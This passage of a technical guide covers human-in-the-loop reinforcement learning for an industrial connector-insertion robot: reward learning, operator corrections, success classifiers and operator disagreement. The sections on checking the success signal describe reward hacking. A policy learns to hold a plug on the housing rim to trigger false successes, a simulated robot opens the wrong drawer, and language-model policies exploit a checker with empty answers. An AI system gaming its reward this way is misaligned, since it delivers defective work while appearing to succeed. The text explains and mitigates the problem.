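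| 10-minute clips, no reward model | 112.2, 111.3, 109.7 | 1,857, 4,376, 1,575 |

A rejected clip doesn't show which minute was at fault. In a long clip, one violation also lowers the estimated reward for many harmless states, so the reward model learns the limit imprecisely. Short clips locate the limit well but don't capture the delayed benefit of extra biomass. Mixing lengths gave the most consistent results. An inspector's rejection of a connector, like the rejection of a long clip, doesn't show which moment in the process was at fault.

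The last row comes from a method that skips the reward model and moves the policy directly towards the actions in preferred clips. It scored highest by settling slightly above the limit, and its best policy exceeded that limit 12% of the time. A plant with a hard limit should write it into the reward or the controller and use preferences for the remaining trade-offs.

### Learning a reward from old plant data

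Plants have years of logs that contain no comparisons between behaviours. Inverse reinforcement learning can use these logs by looking for a reward under which the logged behaviour would have been nearly the best choice. Mowbray, Smith and colleagues argue in *Using process data to generate an optimal control policy* that it can recover the manual adjustments operators make but can't put into numbers. However, they tested the method on a simulated reactor, using behaviour from conventional automatic controllers rather than people.

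The reward is again a weighted sum. For both temperature and concentration, its six features measure how close the process is to its setpoint, how much error has built up, and how the error is changing. Training alternates between finding the best policy for the current weights and shifting the weights by a fraction of the difference between the logged features and that policy's features. The weight update is the same as for the corrected push, except that it compares whole runs instead of two pushes. The method needs a model of the process because every change of weights requires training a new policy.

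Logs from a well-tuned controller produced weights that rewarded being close to the setpoints. Logs from a sluggish controller produced weights of −0.26 and −0.18 on closeness, so the inferred reward penalised reaching the setpoint. Many of the logged runs had never reached it, so a reward for staying away fitted them. Mowbray and colleagues mainly blame the demonstrations but also suspect that the reward lacked some necessary features. Further training on the true goal corrected the policy in 24 minutes.

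That repair was possible because the goal was known, but an engineer who already knows the goal has less need to infer it. Real operators' logs would also contain needless adjustments, like those in Deming's funnel experiment. Inverse reinforcement learning treats these as nearly optimal too, and searches for a reward that would make them so. The inferred weights are probably most useful for diagnosis. If the weight on reaching the setpoint is negative, the engineer can see that something is wrong with the logs or the features before running any policy on the plant.

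### Changing the scene instead of the motion

A person who drags a robot arm away from a laptop also changes the arm's posture, its path length and its distance from everything else on the table, so it is unclear which change the person wanted. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, remove most of this ambiguity by replaying the same motion in a virtual scene while the person moves objects until the motion becomes acceptable. Because only the objects move, the edit can be explained only by their positions.

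In Ngui and colleagues' main test, a cup stood beside a laptop, and the arm had to avoid only the laptop. None of the models trained on corrections to the arm identified which object mattered, and all of them learned to avoid the area where both had stood. When trained on edits that moved the laptop away, a model that used each object's position relative to the gripper learned something close to the right rule, but two more flexible models avoided too wide an area. The researchers made all the edits themselves and have not tested the method with users, so nobody knows whether an operator would find it natural.

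A connector cell can use the idea without virtual reality. An engineer who wants to know why operators soften the final push can replay the same 12 N push with a different housing, then a different fixture, and ask them each time whether the push is acceptable.

### When the real reason is missing from the features

Suppose the fixture that holds the housings has worn. A 12 N push now tips the housing and an 8 N push doesn't, so the operator lowers the force. The features don't describe the fixture, so the update can only raise the penalty on force under all conditions. After maintenance replaces the fixture, the reward still ranks 8 N for 4 s above 12 N for 3 s. At 1,000 attempts a shift, the extra second adds about 17 minutes, and stiffer connectors may no longer seat at all. Further training makes this worse because it pushes the policy toward whatever the wrong reward overrates.

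Adding the missing feature helps if the engineer knows what it is. Suppose a camera measures the tilt of the housing, which is 2 degrees under the hard push and 0 under the soft one. If each correction changes only the weight on tilt, starting from 0, four corrections are enough to reverse the ranking on the worn fixture. On a new fixture, neither push tilts the housing, so the faster one still scores higher, at −4.2 against −4.8.

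A neural network that learns its own features has the same problem, because it can build them only from the cell's sensor data. If no sensor registers the tilt or the wear, the network will also attribute the correction to force.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) points out that keeping track of uncertainty about the weights doesn't help either, because such methods still assume that one of the possible sets of weights is right. A longer study, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), adds a second unknown, β, to the choice model, so that the probability of a correction is proportional to *e*^(β*R*). (This β is unrelated to the gate in OHP-RL.) A high β means the person's input fits the reward closely, and a β of 0 means it looks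 random. For the two pushes with a score difference of 0.25, the model gives the operator's choice a probability of 50% at a β of 0, 56% at 1 and 92% at 10. Doubling all the weights would have the same effect as doubling β, so the study fixes the overall size of the weights before comparing.

The robot then estimates the weights and β together. In one example, its features were efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. From a demonstration that kept a cup near the table, the robot inferred the right weights and a high β. When a real person gave this demonstration imperfectly, β was moderately high. Another demonstration flawlessly kept the cup away from a person's body, but distance to the body was not one of the features. The robot could not tell which weights were right, and it estimated β at its lowest values. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with someone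 should stop and ask when β is low for every set of weights. A robot that only receives occasional corrections could discard the input and carry on.

A plant can run a crude version of this check by hand. If an operator changes the push from 12 N for 3 s to 14 N for 4 s, force and time both increase, so no reward that penalises both can score the new push higher. The operator must have had another reason for the change, perhaps a stiff latch. Without the check, the simple update raises the weight on force from −0.1 to 0, so a single correction removes the penalty for force. Preventing weights from reaching 0 or changing sign is an easy safeguard.

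The worn fixture would still pass both tests, though. The assumption that force matters can explain a reduction from 12 N to 8 N, so β stays high and nobody gets an alert. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake a missing feature for slight noise, especially when it has many other features that could explain the input. They expect the contradiction to show only after much more input.

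In a plant, engineers can use the log to find that contradiction sooner. Suppose operators soften the push in 30 of 50 attempts on one fixture and in 1 of 50 on another. A reward based only on force and time has to predict the same rate for both, about 31% if it fits the pooled data, when the actual rates are 60% and 2%. Engineers can look for the missing feature by splitting the corrections by fixture, material lot and tool wear and checking which groups the reward predicts poorly.

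If a correction remains unexplained, asking the operator about it is better than discarding it, since the operator may be reacting to something the sensors miss. The cell can hold the correction back from training and prompt the operator for a reason code, plus a few words if no code fits. If the operator answers "housing tips", a technician can promptly inspect the fixture, and the engineer can add a tilt measurement and refit the weights to the stored corrections.

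## Checking the success signal against product quality

The connector cell's main reward comes from a success classifier that judges camera images. The classifier's mistakes pass into the critic and then into the policy, and some go undetected until the part reaches the electrical test.

### Building a success classifier

Luo and colleagues train a new classifier for each HIL-SERL task. An operator steers the robot through about ten attempts, which takes around five minutes and typically yields 200 images of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one. The classifier learns to tell the two sets apart. If it keeps making the same mistake, the operator can collect more images of that situation for another round of training. Accuracy on evaluation images is generally above 95%. It is 97% for the memory card, 96% for the USB connector and 95% for the solid-state drive.

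Those percentages count missed successes and false positives together. On a test set of 1,200 images with the same mix, a classifier that always answers "unfinished" is right 83% of the time, and one with 95% accuracy gets 60 images wrong. If all 60 are missed successes, the classifier overlooks 30% of the finished insertions but never issues a false reward. If all 60 are false positives, it reports success on 6% of the unfinished images. An engineer should measure the two rates separately, because missed successes slow learning, while false positives change what the policy learns.

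### What a 1% error rate does to an attempt

Even a false-positive rate of 1% per frame is too high. The classifier checks all 100 frames of an attempt, and the attempt ends with a reward at the first positive. If the errors are independent, the chance of a false success in an attempt that never seats the connector is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} = 0.63.$$

To bring that below 1%, the classifier may err on no more than about one frame in 10,000.

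One remedy is to require several positives in a row. How well this works depends on how long an error lasts. In both columns of the table, 1% of unfinished frames get a false positive.

| Positives needed for a reward | False successes, independent errors | False successes, errors lasting 10 frames on average |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 63% | 10% |
| Two in a row | 1% | 9% |
| Five in a row | practically none | 7% |

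Errors that persist across frames affect fewer attempts, but waiting for more frames barely removes them. They are also the more likely kind in this cell, because when a plug rests on the rim of the housing with the gripper in front of the latch, the image a tenth of a second later looks almost the same. *On the Utility of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Policy Learning* (2026) lists such occlusion of critical spatial information among the core challenges of insertion tasks.

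A second sensor helps more than extra frames because it tends to fail in different situations from the camera. In *Inference-time Policy Steering via Vision and Touch* (2026), an insertion counts as a success only if the robot goes to the correct side of the table and the peg enters a hole. To count a success, the connector cell could require a positive image, the right gripper depth and slight resistance when the robot pulls back.

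The engineer should then test whole attempts instead of single frames. An operator can steer 300 attempts so that they stop just short of seating, varying how they fall short as much as possible. If none of them receives a reward, the false-success rate for failures of that kind is probably below 1%.

### How training finds the errors

The images in a test set are fixed, but those the classifier sees during training change as the policy learns. For example, the classifier might wrongly report success on one frame in ten when the plug rests on the rim. If 1% of the test images show that pose, these errors lower the measured accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. But a policy that reaches the rim at step 40 and holds still there will almost certainly get a reward before step 100, provided that the errors vary from frame to frame. With gamma at 0.99, holding still on the rim is worth about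 0.62 at the start of the attempt. Seating the connector properly at step 80 is worth 0.45, even if it always works, so training moves the policy towards the rim.

This is reward hacking, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as exploiting a loophole in the reward function instead of solving the intended task. The underlying problem is reward misspecification, since the policy is rewarded for connectors that look seated even if they don't work.

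*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 ways to check robot behaviour, sets a stricter standard for checks used as rewards than for checks used in other ways. Average accuracy is enough for picking good demonstrations from a fixed collection, because the errors average out, but a training reward must have no region of wrong scores that a policy can exploit. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the same problem in language models, adds that a policy can exploit a systematic false positive only if it can reach the trigger. In one experiment it covers, the policy discovered such an error and training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs. Empty answers made up 88% of the false positives.

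A policy learning to insert connectors will touch the rim constantly, so it can easily reach that trigger. Rarer triggers can be dangerous too. In simulated control tasks in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), random motion was very unlikely to find a zone that gave a false reward, but a standard off-policy algorithm still learned to exploit it consistently once a single episode's goal happened to lie inside it. In the connector cell, one clumsy takeover that passes through a falsely rewarded pose might be enough to teach the policy to exploit it, since the takeover's records stay in the replay buffer.

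### Reward hacking on robots

The best-documented recent cases come from policies trained in simulation, and no plant seems to have published one from its own line. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026, not the HIL-SERL group) describes a simulated robot trained to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a general model that scores camera images against a written instruction. Training made the robot open both the right drawer and the wrong one more often. The researchers then ran the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

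| Reward used in training | Right drawer opened | Failed by opening the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| The simulator's record of the middle drawer | 20.0% | 10.0% |

An engineer who only watched the success rate would have approved the Robometer policy. The model's overall accuracy gave no warning either, because most failures hardly moved any drawer and were easy to recognise. On average, Robometer scored successes at 0.64, wrong-drawer failures at 0.61 and all attempts together at 0.32. If training keeps the policy fairly close to its starting point, the best it can do is to reweight the outcomes that the starting policy already produces:

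$$p_{\text{new}} \propto p_{\text{old}}\, e^{k r}$$

where *r* is the outcome's score and *k* grows as training moves the policy further. With a small *k*, any outcome that scores above the average becomes more frequent, including a failure.

The same thing can happen with connectors. Say the starting policy seats 20% of them (score 0.9), leaves 10% half-seated (score 0.8) and fails visibly on the other 70% (score 0.1). With *k* at 3, the seated share rises to 59% and the half-seated share to 22%.

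This calculation needs only the starting policy, so an engineer can do it before training. The engineer runs the policy, labels each attempt by hand, scores it with the classifier, and compares the average score of the worrying failure with the overall average. Here the failure averages 0.8 and all attempts average 0.33, so the classifier needs work. If the failure can only replace successes, the engineer should compare it with the successes alone. In CriticHack, this check took 120 to 512 attempts and correctly predicted the outcome of nine training studies, though the researchers made two of the predictions after training. They repaired the reward by scoring re-rendered images with the other drawers put back in place, which requires a simulator. They also avoided the problem by training a classifier for the task on true outcomes, so a plant's best option is probably to collect its own images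 of half-seated connectors as negative examples.

Handwritten rewards can have similar flaws. Some rewards for insertion measure how far points along the part are from their final positions, so pushing down can earn credit before the part is aligned. Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *InsertAnything*, multiply the reward for depth by

$$e^{-\kappa d_{xy}}\cdot\mathbf{1}[d_R<\epsilon_R],$$

where *d*_xy is the sideways error and *d*_R the rotation error. If κ is 1 per millimetre, a part that is 2 mm off earns only 14% of the usual reward for going deeper, and a part with too much rotation earns none. With this reward and force feedback from the fingertips, a policy trained on one simulated hexagonal peg succeeded in 95% of trials across eight real insertion tasks that it had never seen.

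Rewards for progress may also rise while a part is slipping away, because many progress models learn from successful demonstrations, with elapsed time as the measure of progress. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adds recordings in which annotators marked stalls, losses and recoveries, and trains the model to score the moment after a loss lower than the moment before it. On three real insertion tasks, policies with this reward reached 60% success after 30 minutes, compared with 23% for a success reward alone. For progress, the system rewards only the discounted change in the estimate, and these rewards cancel out over an attempt apart from a constant. A wrong estimate can therefore slow learning but doesn't change which policy is best, as long as the success reward is right.

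During training, an engineer should also keep at least one measure of success out of the reward. Wan and colleagues propose running the attempts that the training classifier accepted through checks the policy has never trained on, and reporting the share that fail. In the connector cell, the electrical test can serve as this check. If the reward rises while more parts fail the test, the engineer should stop training and look at the images.

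### Updating the classifier from confirmations

A classifier that passes every test may fail a month later because somebody replaced a lamp. HIL-SERL trains its classifier before the policy trains and then leaves it unchanged. *EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps updating its classifier while the policy trains.

When the operator confirms that the task is done, that frame becomes a positive example. Every other frame becomes a provisional negative, even if the classifier issued a reward for it, so the classifier can't turn its own false positives into examples of success. Each update uses five negatives per positive and keeps the new classifier close to the original. The system accepts the update only if its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positives and on negatives, exceeds 92% on examples held back from training. It then moves the classifier in use a tenth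 of the way towards the new one. A reward requires either a confirmation or two consecutive frames with a success probability above 0.95.

Zhang and colleagues tested the classifier on a low-cost arm and changed the scene twice during training. When the arm had to push candy, the classifier's agreement with the operator's confirmations recovered after both changes and ended at about 96%, compared with about 46% for the fixed classifier. When the arm had to stow a medicine box, agreement fell to about 65% after one change and recovered to about 91%, while the fixed classifier ended at about 40%. Guessing would give 50%, so the fixed classifiers ended up no better than chance.

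These figures come from one training run per task, and the classifier can agree with the confirmations and still be wrong. Task success is better evidence. In changed light, the complete system pushed the candy successfully in 93% of trials and stowed the box in 73%, compared with 70% and 47% without the classifier updates.

The provisional negatives are the least reliable labels. A missing confirmation may mean that the connector wasn't seated, but the operator may also have been late or looked away, or the classifier may have ended the attempt first. If operators confirm the same share of successes under all conditions, the classifier can still rank images correctly. But if they confirm 90% of good insertions into white housings and only 60% into black ones, because black latches are hard to see, the classifier learns to score insertions into black housings lower even when they are equally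 good.

A second button for failures would replace many provisional negatives with real ones. The engineer can also leave out the last second before each confirmation, when the connector may already be seated, and treat a reward without a confirmation as unlabelled until the part passes its test. EvoHIL treats confirmations as correct, so a half-seated connector that looks fine to the operator becomes a trusted example of success.

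### When the defect appears later

In HIL-SERL's memory card task, a card counted as inserted before its locking mechanism engaged, because this made the task easier to reset. An extra push could lock it afterwards, and the computer started after the full assembly. On a production line, a connector whose latch hasn't engaged may pass both the camera check and the operator's check, then fail the electrical test an hour later. The replay buffer holds this missed failure as a success.

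Correcting the buffer requires matching each test result to the attempt it belongs to. The safest link is a serial number on the housing, which the cell reads before insertion and the test station reads again. A tray number and position also work if nobody rearranges the parts. Matching by time is risky because the cell makes a part about every 29 seconds, so a small delay on the conveyor can cause a defect to be matched to the neighbouring part. Rework also changes the order of the parts.

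Once each part is linked to the attempt that produced it, the pipeline can look up a failed part's attempt and change the reward on its last step. The critic then lowers its values for the earlier steps as training samples them again. HIL-SERL stores the steps of an operator takeover in two buffers, so if a takeover led to the defect, the pipeline has to correct both copies.

EvoHIL leaves stored rewards unchanged, which gives the critic a stable history. PEBBLE, a preference-learning method in Wan and colleagues' survey, relabels stored experience whenever its reward model changes. When test results arrive late, relabelling makes more sense because an electrical test is better evidence than the image it contradicts.

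With an hour's delay, about 125 attempts have an untested reward at any time. At a defect rate of 2%, two or three of those rewards are wrong, which training can tolerate. If the policy has started leaving plugs on the rim, most of these rewards may be wrong, so a sudden rise in test failures should pause training at once.

A test failure should change the reward only if the insertion caused it. An open contact on one pin may come from the insertion, but a cable with the wrong resistance was bad before it arrived. If the plant tests only one part in ten, the other nine should count as unknown rather than good. The classifier should also train on the last images of each failed attempt as negative examples. If these look the same as images of good parts, adding more won't help, and the cell needs a sensor that can detect the defect.

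### Speed against defects

A correct success signal doesn't show how much quality the plant would give up for speed. For example, one policy for the cell might make 125 parts an hour with 2% defects, and another might make 140 with 5%. If each part counts as 1 and each defect subtracts a penalty *c*, an hour is worth 125 − 2.5*c* with the slower policy and 140 − 7*c* with the faster one.

| Cost of a defect, in parts | Slower policy | Faster policy |
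|---|---|---|
| 1 | 122.5 | 133 |
| 3.3 | 116.7 | 116.7 |
| 20 | 75 | 0 |

The faster policy is better if a defect costs less than about 3.3 times as much as the part (15/4.5), but much worse if it costs 20 times as much.

The few defects that the electrical test misses can account for most of this cost. If the test catches 95 of 100 defects at a rework cost of 2 parts each, and the other five reach customers at a cost of 400 parts each, the average cost is about 22 parts per defect.

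In training, a good part would earn 1 and a defective one 1 − *c*, where *c* is the cost of a defect measured in good parts. Discounting also rewards speed, but usually by the wrong amount. Going from 125 to 140 parts an hour saves 3.1 seconds per part, or 31 steps if the whole saving comes from the insertion. With gamma at 0.99, training favours the faster policy until *c* reaches 7.6. At 0.97, the value HIL-SERL used for memory cards, that threshold rises to 14.5. If the true value of *c* is 5, both settings favour the faster policy even though it loses the plant money. A gamma of about 0.996 would match the plant's break-even point, but engineers also choose gamma to make learning work, so they should compare the finished policies on measured output and defects.

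The quality manager, who answers for the defects that escape, is the best person to set *c*, using the finance department's figures for scrap, rework and returns. The engineer who trains the policy shouldn't choose it alone. Production managers should have a say, but they often answer for output. For a connector in an airbag circuit, the plant should set a hard limit on defects instead of a price. Whoever sets *c* should record it with the policy version, so that nobody mistakes a change in *c* for a change in the process.

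If nobody sets the number, the operators' corrections may set it by default. An operator whose shift board shows parts per hour has a reason to take over whenever the robot pauses above a housing, especially if the test results go to another department. Training on those takeovers can teach the policy to hurry, however the engineer uses them.

The engineer can check for this by comparing test results for corrected and uncorrected attempts, and for corrections made late in a shift and those made earlier. If rushed takeovers save two seconds per part but raise defects from 2% to 5%, they are worthwhile only when a defect costs less than about 2.2 parts. If a defect costs 20 parts, those takeovers don't belong in the training data, and the shift board should show the number of parts that passed the test.

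## When operators disagree or react at different times

Over a year, the connector cell's log might record corrections from a dozen operators on three shifts. The operators won't all correct the same things, and none of them will react to the same jam the same way every time. Shifts may also follow different instructions, and operators may use equally good methods that can't be combined. Each of these problems needs a different remedy.

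### Four sources of inconsistency

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, measured how much the timing of one person's interventions varies. They collected 100 videos of a robot failing at 52 manipulation tasks, and two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would step in. For both operators, more than half of the interventions differed in timing by over 10 frames, which at 30 frames a second is over a third of a second, or more than three steps in the connector cell. The second operator varied more, with 39% of interventions differing by 20 to 50 frames and 13% by more than 100 frames, or over 3.3 seconds. Seeing each failure several times should have made the operators more consistent than they would be on a production line, although watching a screen with nothing at stake may have had the opposite effect. If people mostly react to stalled progress, as Teegavarapu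 and colleagues found, no single frame is the right moment to step in.

Operators also differ in how much they intervene. In the imitation-learning study *I3L* (2026), three people with different levels of experience taught a robot to hang up mugs, with 25 attempts each in every round. One person's intervention share started at 34.6%, and the other two started at about 16%. After three rounds, the cumulative shares had fallen to 19.9%, 14.7% and 11.8%. If different operators supervise two policies, a difference in takeover rates may therefore reflect the operators rather than the policies.

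Shifts can disagree even when every operator is consistent. Suppose the early shift has orders to stop at any scrape and the late shift has orders to stop only at a jam. The early shift interrupts 60% of tilted insertions and the late shift 10%. If both shifts see the same number of tilted insertions, the pooled log gives a rate of 35%, which matches neither instruction. No algorithm can work out from this log which instruction management prefers, so a manager has to choose one. The cell should also log which instruction applied to each correction.

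*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* gives its operators a written procedure, because the timing of interventions strongly affected training:

1. Steer the first three to five attempts all the way to success.
2. When the robot then goes badly wrong, leave it alone until the attempt times out.
3. If it goes wrong twice in the same place, step in earlier next time, where the deviation began.
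4. After five failures in a row, demonstrate the whole task again.

The researchers admit that operators can't follow this strictly. A plant would also have to change the second rule wherever a mistake can break a part. Expert Intervention Learning treats uncorrected steps as acceptable, so under this rule it would learn to accept a severe mistake that the operator left alone on purpose.

Another problem arises when operators use different methods that work equally well. Suppose one operator approaches the housing from 3 mm to the left and another from 3 mm to the right, both to avoid a raised key. A policy that minimises the squared error to both sets of actions outputs their average, 0 mm, and hits the housing. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) lists this averaging of valid strategies as an open problem in the field.

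Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, tested this with demonstrations from real operators on simulated tasks. On one task, some operators moved across the table and then down to a nut, while others moved down first and then across. The researchers trained a base policy on one proficient operator's demonstrations, added another batch from a single operator and retrained the policy.

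| Success rate | Base policy | With operator 1 | With operator 4 | With operator 4, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square nut | 38.7% | 54.3% | 27.3% | 37.3% |
| Round nut | 13.3% | 26.7% | 7.3% | 13.3% |
| Hammer placement | 24.7% | 38.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

In the two nut tasks, operator 1 had supplied the base demonstrations. The filter uses five networks trained on those demonstrations. When the networks predict similar actions, the filter removes new actions that differ too much from their predictions. When the predictions vary, it keeps all new actions. Filtering undid most of the damage in the nut tasks but none in hammer placement. Guiding people while they demonstrated worked better. Gandhi and colleagues showed new operators five runs in the base operator's style and gave them a live signal for incompatible actions. The resulting demonstrations raised success by up to 25%, while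 unguided demonstrations lowered it by as much as 20%.

Differences in operators' skill may harm training more than differences in their methods. In a simple simulation with scripted operators, *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* (2026) found that mixing demonstrations that passed a wall on opposite sides did no harm, because the robot's state shows which side it is on. But demonstrations from six operators of mixed skill lowered success by 38 to 49 points compared with the same number of demonstrations (270) from one operator. In the connector cell, the risk from differing methods would come at the start of the approach, when the connector is directly above the housing and its position doesn't yet favour a side.

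### Measuring agreement before training

An engineer can measure how often operators disagree before their disagreement affects the policy. Two operators separately watch 200 recorded attempts and press a button if they would step in. At 10 seconds per attempt, this takes a little over half an hour. The recordings should come from attempts that nobody corrected, because each of these produced a part that went on to the electrical test. If 2% of parts fail that test, a random sample would include only about four failures, so the engineer deliberately includes 30.

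| Who would step in | Recordings | Parts that later failed the test |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 20 | 18 |
| Only operator A | 20 | 2 |
| Only operator B | 10 | 6 |
| Neither | 150 | 4 |

The operators agree on 170 of the 200 recordings, or 85%. This sounds good, but most of the agreement comes from the 150 attempts that neither would interrupt. A would step in 20% of the time and B 15%. Two people pressing the button at random at those rates would agree on 0.20 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.85, or 71%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement:

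$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}}-p_{\text{chance}}}{1-p_{\text{chance}}} = \frac{0.85-0.71}{1-0.71} = 0.48.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. With 200 recordings, the 95% confidence interval for this result is roughly 0.31 to 0.65.

Many factories already test their inspectors this way, in an attribute agreement study. Typically, about three inspectors judge the same 50 or so parts two or three times each, in random order. The engineer compares each inspector's judgements with their own earlier ones, with the other inspectors' and with a reference. A common rule of thumb treats a kappa above 0.75 as good and one below 0.40 as poor. The quality department can probably run the operators' test with the procedures and software it already has.

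Repeating the test a week later shows how much of the disagreement comes from each operator's own variation. If both operators match their own earlier judgements with a kappa of 0.6, the kappa between them can hardly exceed 0.6, even if they apply the same standards. A kappa of 0.48 between them then reflects little real difference in standards. If they match their own judgements at 0.9 instead, most of the disagreement comes from different standards.

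In this example, B catches 24 of the 30 parts that fail the electrical test and interrupts 6 good parts, while A catches 20 and interrupts 20 good parts. B's kappa against the test is 0.76 and A's is 0.48, so B judges these failures better despite stepping in less often. Greater caution alone doesn't explain the difference, because A lets through 10 of the 30 parts that B stops.

Agreement between operators doesn't show that a correction was needed. Two people who both adjust for random variation can agree every time.

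### Estimating error rates without a reference

The electrical test can't detect a scraped contact, so it can't settle who is right about scrapes. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for such cases, which they applied to doctors' conflicting assessments of patients. It estimates the true answers and each person's error rates together:

1. For each recording, take the share of operators who would step in as a first guess at the probability that stepping in is right.
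2. Use these probabilities to estimate how often each operator steps in when it is needed and when it isn't.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability for each recording, giving more weight to more accurate operators.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose 15% of the recorded attempts scrape a contact. The method estimates that B steps in on 90% of the scrapes and 2% of the clean attempts, while A and a third operator, C, step in on 50% and 5%. If B alone would stop an attempt, the odds that it scrapes are

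$$\frac{0.15}{0.85}\times\frac{0.90}{0.02}\times\left(\frac{0.50}{0.95}\right)^2 = 2.2,$$

which is a probability of 69%. If A alone would stop it, the probability is 9%. A majority vote would reject both.

An engineer can also apply the error rates to ordinary takeovers, where only one operator was watching. Scrapes are rarer on the line than in the test. If 2% of attempts scrape, a takeover for a scrape is justified 48% of the time when B makes it and only 17% when A does. The engineer can scale the intervention penalty accordingly, from −1 to −0.48 for B and −0.17 for A.

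The method needs at least three operators. Two operators' yes-or-no answers provide three independent numbers, but the method has to estimate five, namely the share of scrapes and two rates per person. Three operators' answers provide seven numbers, which matches the seven it then has to estimate. Even then, swapping "scrape" and "clean" would explain the answers equally well, so the engineer has to assume that most operators do better than chance. For the related problem of learning from demonstrators of unequal skill, *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) resolves the ambiguity with just one query to an expert.

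The method also assumes that operators make their mistakes independently. If A and C learned the job from the same person and overlook the same scrapes, the method counts their inaction as two separate opinions and treats B's correct calls as false alarms. Inspecting a few parts under a microscope would guard against this.

### Learning a range of outcomes

Dawid and Skene's method models whether an operator would step in, but not when. GAINS, a method from Zhang and colleagues, uses the critic to handle inconsistent timing. It gives a reward of 10 for success and −1 for the step before an intervention, and penalises safety violations. The same motion may then have very different returns depending on who is watching and how quickly they react. GAINS learns the distribution of these returns, whereas an ordinary critic learns only their average. It uses two critics, each of which estimates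 25 points from the lowest likely return to the highest.

GAINS calculates the training targets by pooling the 50 estimates and dropping the two highest, because critics tend to overestimate returns. To choose a motion during training, it samples several candidates from the policy and compares only the lowest half or lowest 70% of their distributions. The table shows the principle with five estimates instead of 50.

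| Candidate motion | Estimated returns | Average of all five | Average of the lowest three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push at once | −1, −1, 8, 9, 10 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Level first, then push | 3, 4, 5, 5, 6 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

An ordinary critic would favour pushing at once. GAINS chooses to level first, because pushing at once sometimes draws an intervention and earns nothing.

The researchers tested GAINS on four simulated tasks, where people decided when to intervene but trained policies supplied the corrective motions. In arranging boxes, GAINS reached 94% success and outperformed RLIF by 44% and HIL-SERL by 67%, although the researchers had added a success reward to RLIF. Choosing motions without the pessimistic rule lowered success on this task by 13.4% and added 28 safety violations on average. On two easier tasks, a method that imitates good actions did about as well as GAINS. On real robots,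 GAINS learned to pick up a spoon and insert a USB connector with over 90% success in 35 to 60 minutes.

But too much pessimism slowed learning. When GAINS considered only the lowest 10% of estimates in a simple picking task, its success rate after 4,000 steps was 10% lower than with the lowest 70%. The experiments didn't vary how inconsistent the interventions were, so the gains may come partly from a better critic in general.

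In a plant, the pessimistic rule would give the strictest operator extra influence. If a nervous operator supervises one shift in five and those shifts produce the lowest returns, they account for 20% of all outcomes but 40% of the lowest half. The policy then learns to satisfy that operator, whether or not their interventions were justified.

### Limiting imitation where corrections vary

SiLRI, the method in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, deals with inconsistent actions instead of inconsistent timing. In 20 demonstrations of hanging a decorative knot on a hook, people moved consistently while picking it up but varied widely near the hook. SiLRI therefore fits an average human action *h*(*s*) and a spread for each state. The policy's loss is

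$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda(s)}\Big[-Q(s,\pi(s))+\lambda(s)\,\lVert\pi(s)-h(s)\rVert^2\Big].$$

The weight λ(*s*) rises when the policy is further from the human average than the spread allows, and otherwise falls towards 0. The policy therefore stays close to people's actions where they are consistent, and mostly follows the critic where they vary.

SiLRI has one tolerance per state for all directions of movement. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, set a tolerance for each direction separately. They come mostly from AGIBOT, the maker of the tablet-loading robots. Their system keeps a large pretrained model fixed and learns small changes to the motions it proposes. A second network predicts how a person would correct each proposal and how much those corrections vary along each dimension. The policy should then keep

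$$\rho=\frac{1}{D}\sum_i\frac{(a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

below 0.3, where *D* is the number of dimensions, *â* the predicted correction and σ its spread. When operators corrected a robot plugging in a phone charger, this spread differed about threefold between joints, so the same deviation counts about nine times as much on the most consistent joint as on the least consistent.

In the example of approaching from the left or right, suppose half of the corrections move 0.5 units left and half move 0.5 right, so the average is 0 and the spread is 0.5. The spread in each of the other five directions is 0.15. SiLRI's limit on the squared distance is the sum of the six spreads plus a margin of 0.1, or 1.35. Moving 0.5 left or right gives a squared distance of 0.25, so the policy can choose either side. But moving down by 0.5 more than the operators did also gives 0.25, so SiLRI allows that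 too. In BEE, moving left gives a ρ of 0.17, which passes, while the extra downward movement gives 1.85, far above BEE's limit.

The researchers tested SiLRI on eight tasks with real robots. It reached about 90% success at opening a cabinet after 15 minutes, 10 to 20 minutes before the other reinforcement-learning methods. In the knot task, it reached 100% after an hour, while HG-DAgger fell to 40% as clumsy corrections accumulated. The researchers also compared a skilled operator, who needed an average of 99 steps to push a T-shaped block into place, with an unskilled one, who needed 125. Late in the hour of training, SiLRI's success rate stayed around 74% across the two operators. HG-DAgger averaged 63%, but its lower confidence limit was 40%. This is weak evidence because there was only one training run per operator, but it suggests that SiLRI depends less on the operator's skill than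 HG-DAgger does.

Zhao and colleagues tested BEE on three real tasks and one in simulation, with three rounds of 20 trials each. RLT, the comparison method, uses the same pretrained model but does not account for how consistent the corrections are.

| Success rate | Before corrections | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90% | 58.3% | 100% |
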